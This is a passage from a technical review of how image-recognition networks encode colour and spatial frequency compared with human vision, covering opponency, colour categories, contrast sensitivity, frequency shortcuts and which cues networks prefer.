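Rafegas and colleagues also tested VGG-M on greyscale versions of ImageNet photographs. Its first guess was wrong for 51.1% of them, compared with 27.5% of the colour originals. Some of that increase may have occurred because the network was trained on colour images. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, avoided this problem by training separate networks on colour and greyscale versions of CIFAR-10. The colour networks were generally more accurate, so colour does help classification.

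Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk (2017), in *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, also found that sensitivity to colour depends on depth. Taylor and Xu (2021), in *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks*, found that the effect of depth varied across five networks. They measured how much a whole layer's activity changed when the same object appeared in different colours. The change grew through most of AlexNet and dropped at the end, shrank overall in VGG-19, and showed no clear trend in the other three. It never fell to zero, so a smaller share of colour-selective units doesn't mean that a layer no longer distinguishes colours.

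### Single and double opponency

Harris and colleagues called a unit colour-opponent if some hues raised its response above its response to a black image and others lowered it below that baseline. A unit that merely prefers red therefore doesn't qualify. To test this, they showed networks uniform images in every hue, one for each degree of the colour wheel. They tested for spatial opponency in the same way, with greyscale gratings, and called a unit double-opponent if it passed both tests.

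Neuroscientists often use the term more narrowly. Hanover College's teaching material on colour vision describes a double-opponent cell as one excited by green and inhibited by red in the centre of its receptive field, with the reverse in the surround. Such a cell helps in finding red berries among green leaves. A single-opponent cell might respond to one colour in the centre and be less active when another appears in the surround.

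The two definitions can disagree. Let $R$ and $G$ each be 0 or 1 in the centre and in the surround. The single-opponent unit computes $G_{\text{centre}} - R_{\text{surround}}$, and the double-opponent unit computes $(G-R)_{\text{centre}} - (G-R)_{\text{surround}}$.

| Image | Single-opponent unit | Double-opponent unit |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform green | 1 | 0 |
| Uniform red | −1 | 0 |
| White centre, black surround | 1 | 0 |
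| Black centre, white surround | −1 | 0 |
| Green centre, red surround | 0 | 2 |
| Red centre, green surround | 0 | −2 |

The unit in the middle column passes both of Harris and colleagues' tests, so they would call it double-opponent. The unit on the right responds to neither uniform colours nor grey patterns, so they would call it unresponsive. Real units are rarely this perfectly balanced, but the paper's figures for double opponency may leave out some units that a neuroscientist would include. Its figures for colour opponency alone are easier to interpret.

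### What a narrow layer changes

The optic nerve has far fewer fibres than the retina has receptors. To imitate this bottleneck, Harris and colleagues used a network with two "retinal" layers followed by up to four more convolutional layers. They varied the second retinal layer from 32 units down to one and trained ten copies of each version on CIFAR-10.

When the second layer had a single unit, that unit was colour-opponent in nearly every network. In wider layers, up to half of the units were not opponent. Opponency also became less common in the layer after a narrow one. Units there still preferred particular hues but no longer responded in opposite directions to different hues.

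Units in narrow layers mostly preferred hues at the extremes of the RGB system, such as green or magenta, in which each channel is either full or empty. Units in wide layers had more varied preferences, including orange-red and a blue between cyan and pure blue. Networks that were both narrow and deep had more units excited by blue and inhibited by yellow, red or green. Harris and colleagues suggest that a narrow layer forces the network to find an efficient code for colour, which later layers can use to pick out specific hues.

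The effect was weaker on larger photographs. In networks trained on ImageNet, opponency rose only when the layer was very narrow, and the difference between successive layers only partly appeared. These networks classified just 5% to 20% of the images correctly, so they are a poor guide to how accurate ImageNet classifiers would behave.

### Why green and magenta?

The main opponent axis in these networks runs from green to magenta, whereas the primate visual system has two main axes, running roughly from red to green and from blue to yellow. This is partly because primate cells compare signals from the L, M and S cones, while a network compares red, green and blue values. Magenta is full red and blue with no green, so a green–magenta unit compares the green channel with the red and blue channels.

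This explains why the axis ends at RGB extremes but not why training favours green and magenta over the other extremes. Before training, the units' preferred hues fell at all six extremes (red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta). Training made green and magenta more common and the other four less common.

Harris and colleagues ran several controls to separate the effect of the input format from that of the photographs:

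- When they shifted every hue in the training images by 90 degrees, the most common preferences moved to the RGB extremes nearest to a 90-degree shift. The orange-red preference moved by exactly 90 degrees, so it depended on the photographs.
- When they converted the images to CIELAB, a colour system with one channel for lightness, one for green against red and one for blue against yellow, nearly the same share of units was opponent. Most now preferred green or blue.
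- When they shuffled the red, green and blue channels at random, most colour opponency disappeared but spatial opponency remained.

Opponency therefore depends on consistent colours in the training images, while the input format affects which colours the units oppose. It was also much weaker in networks trained to read house numbers, a task in which colour helps little.

The statistics of photographs can produce opponent colours without labels. A pixel's red, green and blue values usually rise and fall together, just as the brightness values of neighbouring pixels do. The arithmetic that separates coarse patterns from fine ones therefore also separates colour into a sum, which is brightness, and smaller differences, which are opponent colours.

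Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, studied the autoencoders behind image generators such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX, which compress an image into a smaller array of numbers and then reconstruct it. They used a million small patches of photographs to approximate each encoder as a matrix, then found the patterns it was most sensitive to. In all five autoencoders, these patterns varied in brightness or along two opponent colour directions. In autoencoders with only three channels, one channel controlled brightness and the other two controlled opponent colours. When there were more channels, each channel usually mixed several colours.

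### How colour and form combine

Early layers encode colour in much the same way whatever the object's shape, but in deeper layers the encoding varies with shape. Taylor and Xu tested this with pictures of 50 objects, each in 12 colours matched for brightness and saturation.

If each unit adds a response to colour and a response to shape, changing red to blue changes the layer's activity by the same amount for a hat as for a necklace. Colour and shape are then independent, even though the same units encode both. If a unit responds only to red hats, the colour change affects its response to the hat but not to the necklace.

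Taylor and Xu used representational similarity analysis to compare objects instead of networks. For each object, they measured how differently a layer represents the two colours in each of 66 pairs, then correlated these measurements between objects. A high correlation means that the layer arranges the colours in a similar way for both objects.

The correlations were high in the early layers of all five networks and fell from the middle layers onwards. They also fell for plain silhouettes, though in most networks by less than for textured objects. Coloured bars at different angles gave the same overall result, so the effect doesn't require complex objects.

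Training on objects seems to make colour and form interact, even when colour doesn't reliably identify the object. Taylor and Xu tested whether the correlation falls because networks learn which colours go with which objects, such as yellow with bananas. They used a ResNet-50 trained on stylised photographs, whose colours and textures came from randomly chosen paintings. The correlation fell at least as steeply as in an ordinary ResNet-50, but only slightly in untrained networks.

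Rafegas and Vanrell (2017), in *Color Representation in CNNs*, reached similar conclusions by studying individual units. They found opponent colours in the earliest stage, a wider range of hues after the first layer, and strong mixing of colour and shape in deeper layers. They compared these stages to V1, V2 and later areas of the visual cortex.

### Colour categories without colour names

People see a rainbow as a few bands of colour, although the wavelength changes continuously. Researchers have long debated how much these colour categories come from language and how much from vision. In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* (2022), de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues looked for colour categories in a ResNet-18 trained only to name objects in ImageNet photographs.

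Researchers froze the network, replaced its output layer, and trained the new layer to sort images of a coloured word into classes, each with a narrow band of hues. They then tested the network on every hue to find where its answers switched from one class to the next, and repeated the whole procedure many times with the bands shifted slightly.

If the network encodes hue continuously, the borders between colours should move with the training bands. For example, bands centred on 0 and 60 degrees would put the border at about 30 degrees, and shifting both bands by 20 degrees would move it to about 50. If the network has its own colour categories, the border should stay in the same place when the bands shift.

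The borders mostly stayed in place. Combining results for four to nine classes, de Vries and colleagues found seven borders around the colour wheel. They compared the results with two simulations, one with fixed categories and one in which the borders followed the bands. The network's results overlapped 74% with the fixed-category simulation and 48% with the other, and differed significantly from both. The network therefore had colour categories, but their borders were not completely fixed.

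A second method used an evolutionary algorithm to search for borders without assuming where they were. It started with 100 random sets of seven borders and kept the sets for which the network most quickly learned to group the colours just inside each pair of borders. After about 40 generations, it found nearly the same borders as the first method, except between green and turquoise, where the first method had also found no sharp border.

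Ten people did a similar task, matching a coloured disc to one of seven others. The borders between their colour categories largely agreed with the network's. Both had narrow categories between red and yellow, and green was the widest.

De Vries and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- Hues in their spectrum also differed in brightness, so they repeated the test with varied backgrounds and distracting brightness differences. The borders moved a little but the categories remained.
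- Larger ResNets had similar borders.
- A ResNet-18 trained on the same photographs to tell natural scenes from man-made ones had some stable borders, but they didn't divide the hues as people do.

The last control suggests that object recognition matters, not just the colours in the photographs. But the scene task has only two answers, so the network may have kept less information about colour. Grouping ImageNet's colours with a standard clustering method explained some of the borders, so the photographs probably contribute too.

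### Do networks see small differences as people do?

Agreement between networks and people on seven broad colour categories is little evidence that they agree on finer judgements. *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2023) compared networks with people who judged online how similar colours looked, and reports that the judgements of leading convolutional networks and vision transformers differed strikingly from the human ones.

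In 2025, Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared 16 networks with human similarity judgements of 93 colours. They used representational similarity analysis and a stricter method, Gromov–Wasserstein alignment, which looks for a match between two sets of colours using the distances within each set, without information about which colours correspond. Of these networks, only CLIP models, which are trained to match images with captions, reproduced the fine structure of the human judgements, according to *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026).

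Ehab and colleagues studied still smaller differences, around the discrimination threshold, which is the smallest change a person can detect. They tested more than 50 networks on uniform patches around 18 reference colours at four levels of saturation. Around each reference, a standard formula called CIEDE2000 defined the region of colours that people can't tell apart from it. They sampled 250 colours inside this region and 250 outside, and selected the 250 whose activations were most similar to those for the reference colour. If $k$ of the selected colours lie inside the human region, the score is the overlap between the two sets divided by their union:

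$$\text{IoU} = \frac{k}{500-k}$$

| Selected colours inside the human region | Score |
|---|---|
| 250 (perfect match) | 1 |
| 125 (expected from random choice) | 0.33 |
| 90 | 0.22 |

The best network scored about 0.22, which Ehab and colleagues interpret as weak agreement. But by their definition, choosing colours at random would score about 0.33. Either the calculation differed from its description, or the networks represented colours outside the human region as closer to the reference than those inside it, which would be strange because the colours inside are generally nearer to the reference. The scores are therefore poor evidence of how large the mismatch is.

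Linear probes gave more human-like thresholds. *The “super-importance of hue” in psychophysics, physiology, and AI*, a conference abstract, reports using them on networks trained to recognise objects or match images with text. As in people, the thresholds for changes in hue differed from those for changes in chroma, or vividness. A probe can rely on the activations most useful for telling two colours apart, whereas Ehab and colleagues' similarity measure uses all of them. A network could therefore contain the information for human-like thresholds even if its overall similarities don't reflect them.

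Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, asked whether networks reproduce the gradual way people name colours. They used a model fitted to a survey of 2,496 people, which gives each colour a degree of membership in 86 categories, so a colour can be partly red and partly dark red. They compared this model with 11 vision transformers, using 330 standard colour samples.

Colours with similar names also tend to look similar, so a high correlation may reflect only the physical distances between colours. Igali and Shamoi removed this effect with a partial correlation:

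$$\rho_{\text{partial}} = \frac{\rho_{mf}-\rho_{md}\,\rho_{fd}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{md}^2)(1-\rho_{fd}^2)}}$$

Here $m$ is the network, $f$ is the naming model and $d$ is colour distance by the CIEDE2000 formula. If the network correlated at 0.6 with both the naming model and distance, and those two correlated at 0.7 with each other, the partial correlation between the network and the naming model, controlling for distance, would be only 0.32.

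The table shows six of the networks. The first two columns of numbers are ordinary correlations with the naming model, and the last is the partial correlation.

| Network | Trained to | Flat patches | Shaded spheres | Spheres, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-large | Fill in hidden parts of images | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| DINOv2-base | Match views of an image, without labels | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
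| ViT-base | Predict ImageNet labels | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| CLIP-base | Match images with captions | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SigLIP-large | Match images with captions | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| OpenCLIP-large | Match images with captions | 0.35 | 0.44 | −0.03 |

The two masked autoencoders (MAE) came closest to human colour naming, perhaps because filling in missing parts of an image requires exact colours. The networks also differed in size and training data, so the training task may not be the only cause. All 11 networks grouped colours into the main human categories about equally well, scoring between 0.27 and 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

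CLIP ranked first in the 2025 comparison but not in this one, so the ranking depends on which human judgements researchers use. The networks also differ in how they encode colour in photographs. Probes on the caption-trained networks decoded the main object's colour 12 to 14 percentage points more accurately than the background's. For the masked autoencoders, the gap was 2 points or less.

### Is the test partly to blame?

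RGB input explains some of the difference between the opponent axes of networks and humans, but its effect on fine colour judgements is less clear. The human eye's L and M cones respond to overlapping ranges of wavelengths, and RGB values are a transformed version of the cone signals. Training one copy of a network on cone signals and another on RGB values, then comparing their discrimination thresholds, would show how much the input format affects these judgements.

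Digital images also limit how small a colour difference can be. With the usual 256 levels per channel, raising the green value of a mid-grey pixel by one level changes its colour by about 0.8 CIELAB units. Differences of around one unit are close to the smallest that people can see, so rounding could leave only a few distinct colours inside a threshold region.

Uniform patches are a more obvious problem because networks are trained on photographs, which almost never resemble them. Such patches also can't excite a balanced double-opponent unit, as the earlier table shows, so tests that use them may miss part of how a network encodes colour. Ehab and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest testing textured surfaces and whole objects.

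Igali and Shamoi took a step in that direction by testing models on shaded spheres. CLIP-base's correlation with human naming rose from 0.40 on flat patches to 0.56 on spheres, so the test on flat patches had underestimated the agreement. But its partial correlation fell from 0.24 to 0.21. Shading made CLIP's colour distances more human-like overall, but no closer to the finer structure of human colour names. SigLIP-large's correlation with human naming fell slightly on spheres.

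## Which spatial frequencies do networks rely on, and how do they compare with the human eye?

People can see stripes of medium width at much lower contrast than very wide or very narrow ones. Whether networks show the same pattern depends on how researchers measure it. The evidence is clearer for object recognition, where networks use a much wider range of spatial frequencies than people do.

### The human contrast sensitivity function

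The contrast of a striped pattern is the difference between its highest and lowest brightness divided by their sum. It runs from 0 for uniform grey to 1 for black against white. To measure a person's sensitivity, researchers lower the contrast until the person can only just detect the stripes. Sensitivity is 1 divided by that threshold, so a threshold of 0.005 gives a sensitivity of 200. The contrast sensitivity function plots sensitivity against spatial frequency.

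The eye's sensitivity to grey patterns peaks between about 2 and 4 cycles per degree and falls on either side, while its sensitivity to coloured patterns falls only at high frequencies. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, attribute the fall at low frequencies to lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring cells suppress each other. Cells that receive the same light largely cancel each other out, which weakens the response to gradual changes in brightness. This is useful because such changes often come from the lighting rather than the objects. At high frequencies, the optics of the eye blur fine grey stripes, and the spacing of the cones limits sensitivity to fine coloured ones.

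The curve also varies with the size and brightness of the pattern. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that predicts human sensitivity from these and other properties. Several of the tests below use this model as the human reference.

### Adding a contrast classifier

A network trained to name objects has no output that indicates whether an image contains faint stripes, so researchers have to add one or find a substitute. Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner (2023), in *Contrast sensitivity function in deep networks*, froze 240 trained networks and trained a linear classifier on their features to choose which of two photographs had the higher contrast. They then showed each network pairs of images in which only one contained a striped grating, and recorded the contrast at which the classifier could identify that image.

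The resulting curves resembled the human ones. The brightness curve was an upside-down U, and the colour curve fell only at high frequencies. Networks trained to remove noise from images or to reconstruct them came closest to the human curves, but networks trained to recognise objects also produced human-like curves. These curves appeared in every architecture, in early layers of some and late layers of others. Another study, *Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders* (2021), found that simpler autoencoders matched the human curve more closely.

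Cai and colleagues object that a classifier trained to compare contrast adds its own bias. Photographs contain much more coarse than fine contrast, so a classifier trained on them could learn to weight frequencies unequally even if the underlying network did not. The result is still good evidence that a linear probe can extract human-like sensitivity from these networks, but weaker evidence that the networks themselves favour those frequencies.

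### Comparing activations directly

Cai and colleagues avoided training anything. They gave a network a test image, such as a faint Gabor patch, and a reference image, such as plain grey, and measured the angle between the two lists of activations, $F_T$ and $F_R$:

$$S = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\!\left(\frac{F_T\cdot F_R}{\|F_T\|\,\|F_R\|}\right)$$

A score of 0 means the activations point in the same direction, so the network barely distinguishes the images. The researchers fed the networks unrounded brightness values because the rounding errors in ordinary image files can exceed human thresholds.

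They tested 45 models. Of these, 43 were trained networks, including versions of DINO, DINOv2, OpenCLIP and SAM (which outlines objects), and the encoders of Stable Diffusion. The other two, included for comparison, were the same calculation applied to the image without any network, and ColorVideoVDP, a formula for image quality built to imitate human vision.

Four of the nine tests varied the spatial frequency of grey Gabor patches, grey noise, red–green patches and yellow–violet patches. Two varied the brightness and size of a grey patch. Two measured masking, in which a background pattern makes another pattern harder to see. The last measured how strong a clearly visible pattern appears.

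To score the detection tests, the researchers multiplied the human threshold by factors from 0.5 to 2. Suppose people need a contrast of 0.005 at one frequency and 0.05 at another. Contrasts of 0.01 and 0.1 are both twice the threshold, so they should give equal angles in a network with human-like sensitivity. The score is the rank correlation between the factor and the angle, where 1 is a perfect match. The masking tests used the same scoring method.

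| Test | No network | Best of 43 networks | ColorVideoVDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey patches, by frequency | 0.47 | 0.59 (OpenCLIP) | 0.55 |
| Grey noise, by frequency | 0.46 | 0.66 (OpenCLIP) | 0.78 |
| Red–green patches, by frequency | 0.52 | 0.84 (Stable Diffusion) | 0.75 |
| Yellow–violet patches, by frequency | 0.66 | 0.81 (Stable Diffusion) | 0.93 |
| Grey patches, by brightness | 0.42 | 0.63 (MAE) | 0.90 |
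| Grey patches, by size | 0.90 | 0.97 (SAM) | 0.89 |
| Masking by a grating | 0.51 | 0.95 (DINOv2) | 0.74 |
| Masking by noise | 0.67 | 0.98 (DINOv2) | 0.76 |
| Matching visible contrasts (error, lower is better) | 0.27 | 0.26 (DINOv2) | 0.26 |

No network followed the human detection curve. DINOv2 and the Stable Diffusion encoders responded most to intermediate frequencies, as people do, but the Stable Diffusion encoders lost far more sensitivity at low frequencies. The largest OpenCLIP and SAM-2 models responded erratically from one frequency to the next. Human sensitivity shifts towards low frequencies for coloured patterns, but the networks mostly did not show this shift. On grey patches, only nine of the 43 networks scored higher than the calculation that used no network.

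In dim images, the networks lost sensitivity faster than people do. Cai and colleagues suspect the cause is the training photographs, which are mostly well exposed and contain little information in dark areas.

Networks matched people best on masking, the effect in which a pattern is harder to detect on top of a similar one. The stronger the background pattern, the more contrast people need to detect the one on top. DINOv2 and some versions of OpenCLIP reproduced this relationship closely. Cai and colleagues suggest that photographs are full of overlapping patterns but rarely contain faint stripes on a blank background, so training does little to make networks detect such stripes as people do.

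The contrast-matching test examines contrast constancy, people's ability to judge the contrast of clearly visible stripes almost correctly at any frequency. This helps objects look the same from near and far. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP roughly showed this constancy, except below 1 cycle per degree, where their responses weakened. But only one of the 43 networks had a lower error than the same calculation done on pixels without a network. The angle between a plain image and a striped one depends mostly on contrast, whatever the width of the stripes, so pixels already show much of this constancy, and a network has to preserve it more than learn it.

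Overall, DINOv2 came closest to the human data. All the networks may look slightly more human-like than they are, because the researchers tried several distance measures and kept the one that agreed best with human results. They also had to assume a viewing distance, and a different assumption would shift each network's curve along the frequency axis, so the shape of a curve is more informative than the position of its peak.

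Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, argue that measuring angles between activations is no more neutral than adding a classifier, because a network's later steps may not use those angles. They instead asked eight multimodal language models whether they could see a pattern, using 25 different wordings. Correlations between the shapes of the models' sensitivity curves and the human curve ranged from 0.31 to 0.86. A small Qwen model matched the human curve best in shape but was among the worst in overall level of sensitivity. The results also varied with the wording of the question.

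### Critical-band masking

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) used critical-band masking to find which frequencies matter for recognising objects, as opposed to detecting stripes. The technique, which originated in hearing research, adds noise to an image in one frequency band at a time. If noise in a band ruins recognition, the observer was relying on that band.

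The researchers converted ImageNet photographs to grey, reduced their contrast to 20%, and added noise at four strengths in seven spatial-frequency bands. Each band was one octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. Then 14 people and 76 networks sorted the images into 16 categories, such as bear and bicycle. For each band, the researchers found the noise strength that reduced accuracy to 50%. They then fitted a bell curve to the seven results and measured its width at half its height.

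The human curve was one octave wide (a twofold range of frequencies), with the greatest sensitivity at around 28 to 56 cycles per image. People use a band of similar width to read letters and detect gratings. The networks' bands were wider, ranging from 2.3 octaves (about fivefold) for a vision transformer to almost 6 octaves (roughly sixtyfold) for a ResNet-50. These widths are approximate because the measurements covered only seven frequency bands and a handful of noise strengths, but that alone can't explain such a large gap.

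Networks with narrower bands tended to have more shape bias, meaning they more often classified an image by its shape when its texture suggested a different object. Band width alone explained 29% of the differences in shape bias between networks. Adding the position of the peak and the overall sensitivity to noise raised this to 51%.

The link with robustness is less straightforward. An adversarial attack is a change to an image, often too small to notice, calculated to make a network misclassify it. Adversarial training protects against this by including attacked images in the training data. Among networks trained this way, the more robust ones had wider bands, even further from the human width. Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless suggested that narrowing the band might make networks more robust, because people have narrow bands and are robust.

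Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this suggestion in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They started with networks trained to imitate activity in human visual areas, which makes them harder to fool. Across these networks and their controls, those that relied more on the 28–56 band tended to be more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

The researchers then trained ordinary networks to rely on the same band by scrambling all other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images. The networks came to rely more on the band but became less robust, especially when 50% of the images were scrambled. Training networks to rely on low frequencies made them slightly more robust. The near-perfect correlation was therefore misleading. Imitating the brain probably changes both robustness and frequency use, without one causing the other.

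### Recognising a class from a few frequencies

A network that uses a wide band of frequencies on average can still rely on a very narrow band for a particular class. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, each with its own frequency and direction. A frequency shortcut is a small set of these waves that is enough for a network to recognise a class.

In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) looked for shortcuts in networks trained on ten ImageNet classes. They removed one frequency at a time from the images of a class and recorded how much the network's error rose. They then tested the network on images that kept only the 5% of frequencies whose removal raised the error most.

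A ResNet-18 still recognised 80% of zebras and 54% of container ships from these filtered images, but no wagons. It also classified a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra. After training on images with altered textures, it recognised 98% of Siamese cats from 5% of the frequencies. But it also labelled 55% of the other animals and objects as Siamese cats when they were filtered in the same way, so some of its success came from a bias towards that label.

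Removing frequencies one at a time can miss sets that only work together. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) therefore searched for whole sets. They divided the frequencies into large blocks, tried many random selections of 60% of the blocks, and kept the selections that gave the lowest error for each class. They then repeated the process with smaller blocks inside those selections. After six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies remained ($0.6^6 \approx 0.047$). On the ten-class problem, this method found strong shortcuts for six classes, compared with two for the earlier method.

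It was also fast enough to use on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where it found shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers. The most extreme case was the window screen, a fine regular mesh. Keeping only the chosen frequencies in photographs of window screens raised the share that a ResNet-18 recognised from 66% to 94%.

Most of the shortcuts corresponded to textures. Classes with shortcuts did better than other classes on blurred or noisy photographs, which keep much of their texture, but worse on paintings, cartoons and toys, which don't.

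The 2023 study also qualifies the usual finding that networks learn coarse patterns first. In each of its four sets of artificial images, one class contained waves from only a single frequency band. The network learned that class first whether the band was the lowest or the highest. Networks can therefore learn a distinctive high frequency before coarse patterns.

### Blurring images makes networks more human-like

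If networks use fine detail that people ignore, removing it should make them behave more like people. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* by blurring images before showing them to a network, without retraining it. Blurring acts as a low-pass filter, which lets low frequencies through and weakens high ones.

They measured error consistency, which is how often a network and a person are right or wrong on the same images, compared with chance:

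$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

Two observers who are each right 72% of the time would agree on about 60% of images by chance (0.72² + 0.28²). If they actually agree on 75%, $\kappa$ is about 0.38. The human answers came from a benchmark of distorted images, each shown for 200 milliseconds.

| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
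|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Imagen, an image generator adapted to classify images, held the previous record for human-like errors. It shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which may explain these errors, though some had attributed them to its training as a generator. Shrinking the images for OpenCLIP increased its error consistency with humans by more than Imagen's lead over it. Moderate blurring also made the errors of most other networks tested more human-like, but heavier blurring reversed the gain.

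Wolff and colleagues explain the effect with the human contrast sensitivity function. When an image appears only briefly, human sensitivity shifts towards low frequencies, and the curve falls much less at that end. At 200 milliseconds, the curve looks much like the frequency response of the blur that worked best, which had a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels. Using the human curve as the filter gave an error consistency of 0.365, nearly the same as with the blur.

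Part of the improvement may come from lower accuracy. A network that is right more often than people can't share all their mistakes, and blurring lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to exactly the human level. But lower accuracy alone can't explain the improvement, because random extra mistakes would reduce the agreement. The new mistakes must have fallen disproportionately on images that people also got wrong.

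The explanation is harder to reconcile with critical-band masking. On a 224-pixel image, a blur of 2.5 pixels keeps about 62% of the contrast at 14 cycles per image, 15% at 28 and less than 0.1% at 56, so it removes most of the band that people seemed to need in Subramanian and colleagues' experiment. Those participants had unlimited time, which may have let them use finer detail. Subramanian and colleagues also note that adding noise to a band and removing the band give different results in people. Testing the same observers with both methods at several viewing times would help to separate the effects of method and viewing time.

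### Easy to encode, but not always used

Networks easily encode any frequency that the pixels can carry if the task requires it. *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity* (2019) trained a ResNet-18 to detect gratings in noise and compared it with an ideal observer, a calculation that makes the best possible use of the pixel values. The network's sensitivity was on average 2.86% lower than the ideal observer's, at frequencies up to the finest stripes the simulated sensor could record. A support vector machine, which is a simpler classifier, fell short by 63%. The dips in the curves of networks trained on photographs therefore come from what those networks learned to keep, not from a limit of convolution.

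Networks trained on photographs usually learn coarse patterns first, so these patterns are easier in that sense too. But the networks' decisions also depend on finer detail. When Shao and colleagues calculated the small image changes that most disrupted their networks, all the networks, including those trained to imitate the brain, were more vulnerable at high frequencies than at the lowest ones. Networks use a broad range of frequencies, including fine detail, to recognize objects in general, but a few frequencies can be enough to recognize a zebra or a window screen.

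## Which feature does a network choose when several would work equally well?

A lemon is yellow, oval and finely pitted, and a network could learn to recognise it by any of these features. Ordinary photographs rarely show which one the network relied on, because the features nearly always occur together. Researchers therefore train networks on images in which several features predict the label equally well, then test them on images in which those features no longer occur together. Networks often rely on colour in these experiments, but the ranking of the other features varies, and changing the size of the features can reverse it.

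### Colour before shape, shape before texture

Hermann and Lampinen built an image set called Trifeature from ten shapes, ten colours and ten textures, with 100 pictures of each combination. Each picture shows one object at a random position and angle. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name one feature, such as colour, and tested them on shapes or textures missing from the training images. They then fitted linear probes for all three features to the upper layers. They did the same with their images of large letters made of small ones.

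The order in untrained networks (colour, then shape, then texture) was the same in both architectures. Before training, probes on AlexNet's last convolutional layer could even identify both the large and the small letter with more than 60% accuracy. Accuracy was about 25% in ResNet-50, and guessing would give 4.3% in either network.

Training made the target feature easier for a probe to decode, unless the probe was already perfect before training, and made the other features harder to decode. Training suppressed the other features only partly, since probes for them still did better than chance.

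Hermann and Lampinen then made pairs of features redundant, so that a network could use either one to predict the label. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange. When colour and shape were redundant, colour was much easier to read from the trained network. When shape and texture were redundant, shape was easier to read. In both pairs, the same feature was also easier to read from untrained networks. In AlexNet, training sometimes made the less readable feature even harder to read than before, although it predicted the label perfectly.

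In another version, one feature always predicted the label and a second feature agreed with the label only some of the time. At a setting of 0.5, for example, half of the triangles might be red while the rest had random colours. Training suppressed the second feature by about the same amount whether it was unrelated to the label or agreed with it fairly often. The second feature became slightly easier to read than in the untrained network only when the setting was 0.9.

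A network can also rely more on an easy feature when that feature is less reliable. Hermann and Lampinen showed this with a small fully connected network and lists of 32 ones and zeros instead of images. Half of each list contained an easy feature, which a single weighted sum can extract. The other half contained a hard feature based on XOR, an operation that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so that neither input is informative alone. The network relied more on the easy feature when it matched the label 80% of the time and the hard feature matched it 90% of the time.

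This choice lowers accuracy. If the two features make errors independently, they disagree on 26% of the lists, and the hard feature is right in 69% of those cases. The best strategy is therefore to follow the hard feature every time. The network could learn to do this, because it relied on the hard feature when the easy one was a poor predictor.

### The card-sorting test

Hermann and Lampinen's image experiments used probes. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) instead tested networks' outputs directly. They adapted the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people have to work out the rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes.

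The images show simple shapes on a black background and vary in colour, shape, scale (object size) and orientation. In training, each cue has three values, and all four change together. Class 1 might contain only small red squares at one angle, and class 2 only medium green ellipses at another. The test images contain every combination, so the network's label for a small green square shows whether it follows colour or another cue.

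Scimeca and colleagues scored the same answers once for each cue, counting an answer as correct if it matched that cue. A network that relies only on colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for each of the other cues. Every colour appears equally often with all three shapes, for example, so an answer based on colour matches the shape in a third of the images. A score of 33.3% therefore means the cue had no influence. If a network followed shape on a random 10% of images and colour on the rest, its score for shape would be 0.1 + 0.9/3, or 40%.

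The researchers trained a fully connected network, a small 20-layer ResNet (ResNet20) and a vision transformer, each from ten random starts. All three scored nearly 100% for colour. The fully connected network and the transformer scored about 33.3% for every other cue. ResNet20 also used the other cues a little, scale most, then shape, then orientation. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, scale took its place.

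Scimeca and colleagues also tested the networks on photographs of faces, using ethnicity, gender and age as cues. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. The researchers attribute this to skin colour, but they didn't test colour separately from facial shape. None of the three cues fully explained the networks' accuracy on faces whose cues agreed, so the networks probably also used something the labels didn't cover.

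### Does the most readable cue win?

Hermann and Lampinen's results suggest that training favours whichever cue a linear probe can read best from the untrained network. This rule holds for both of their redundant pairs in both architectures, and for the preference for the easy feature in the lists. Lampinen and colleagues report that the easy property in their experiments had a similar advantage before training, when probes could read it from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

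Deza, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchically Compositional Tasks and Deep Convolutional Networks*, offer a reason why colour is so readable. The average colour of an image with $N$ pixels is a weighted sum with equal weights, calculated separately for red, green and blue:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i$$

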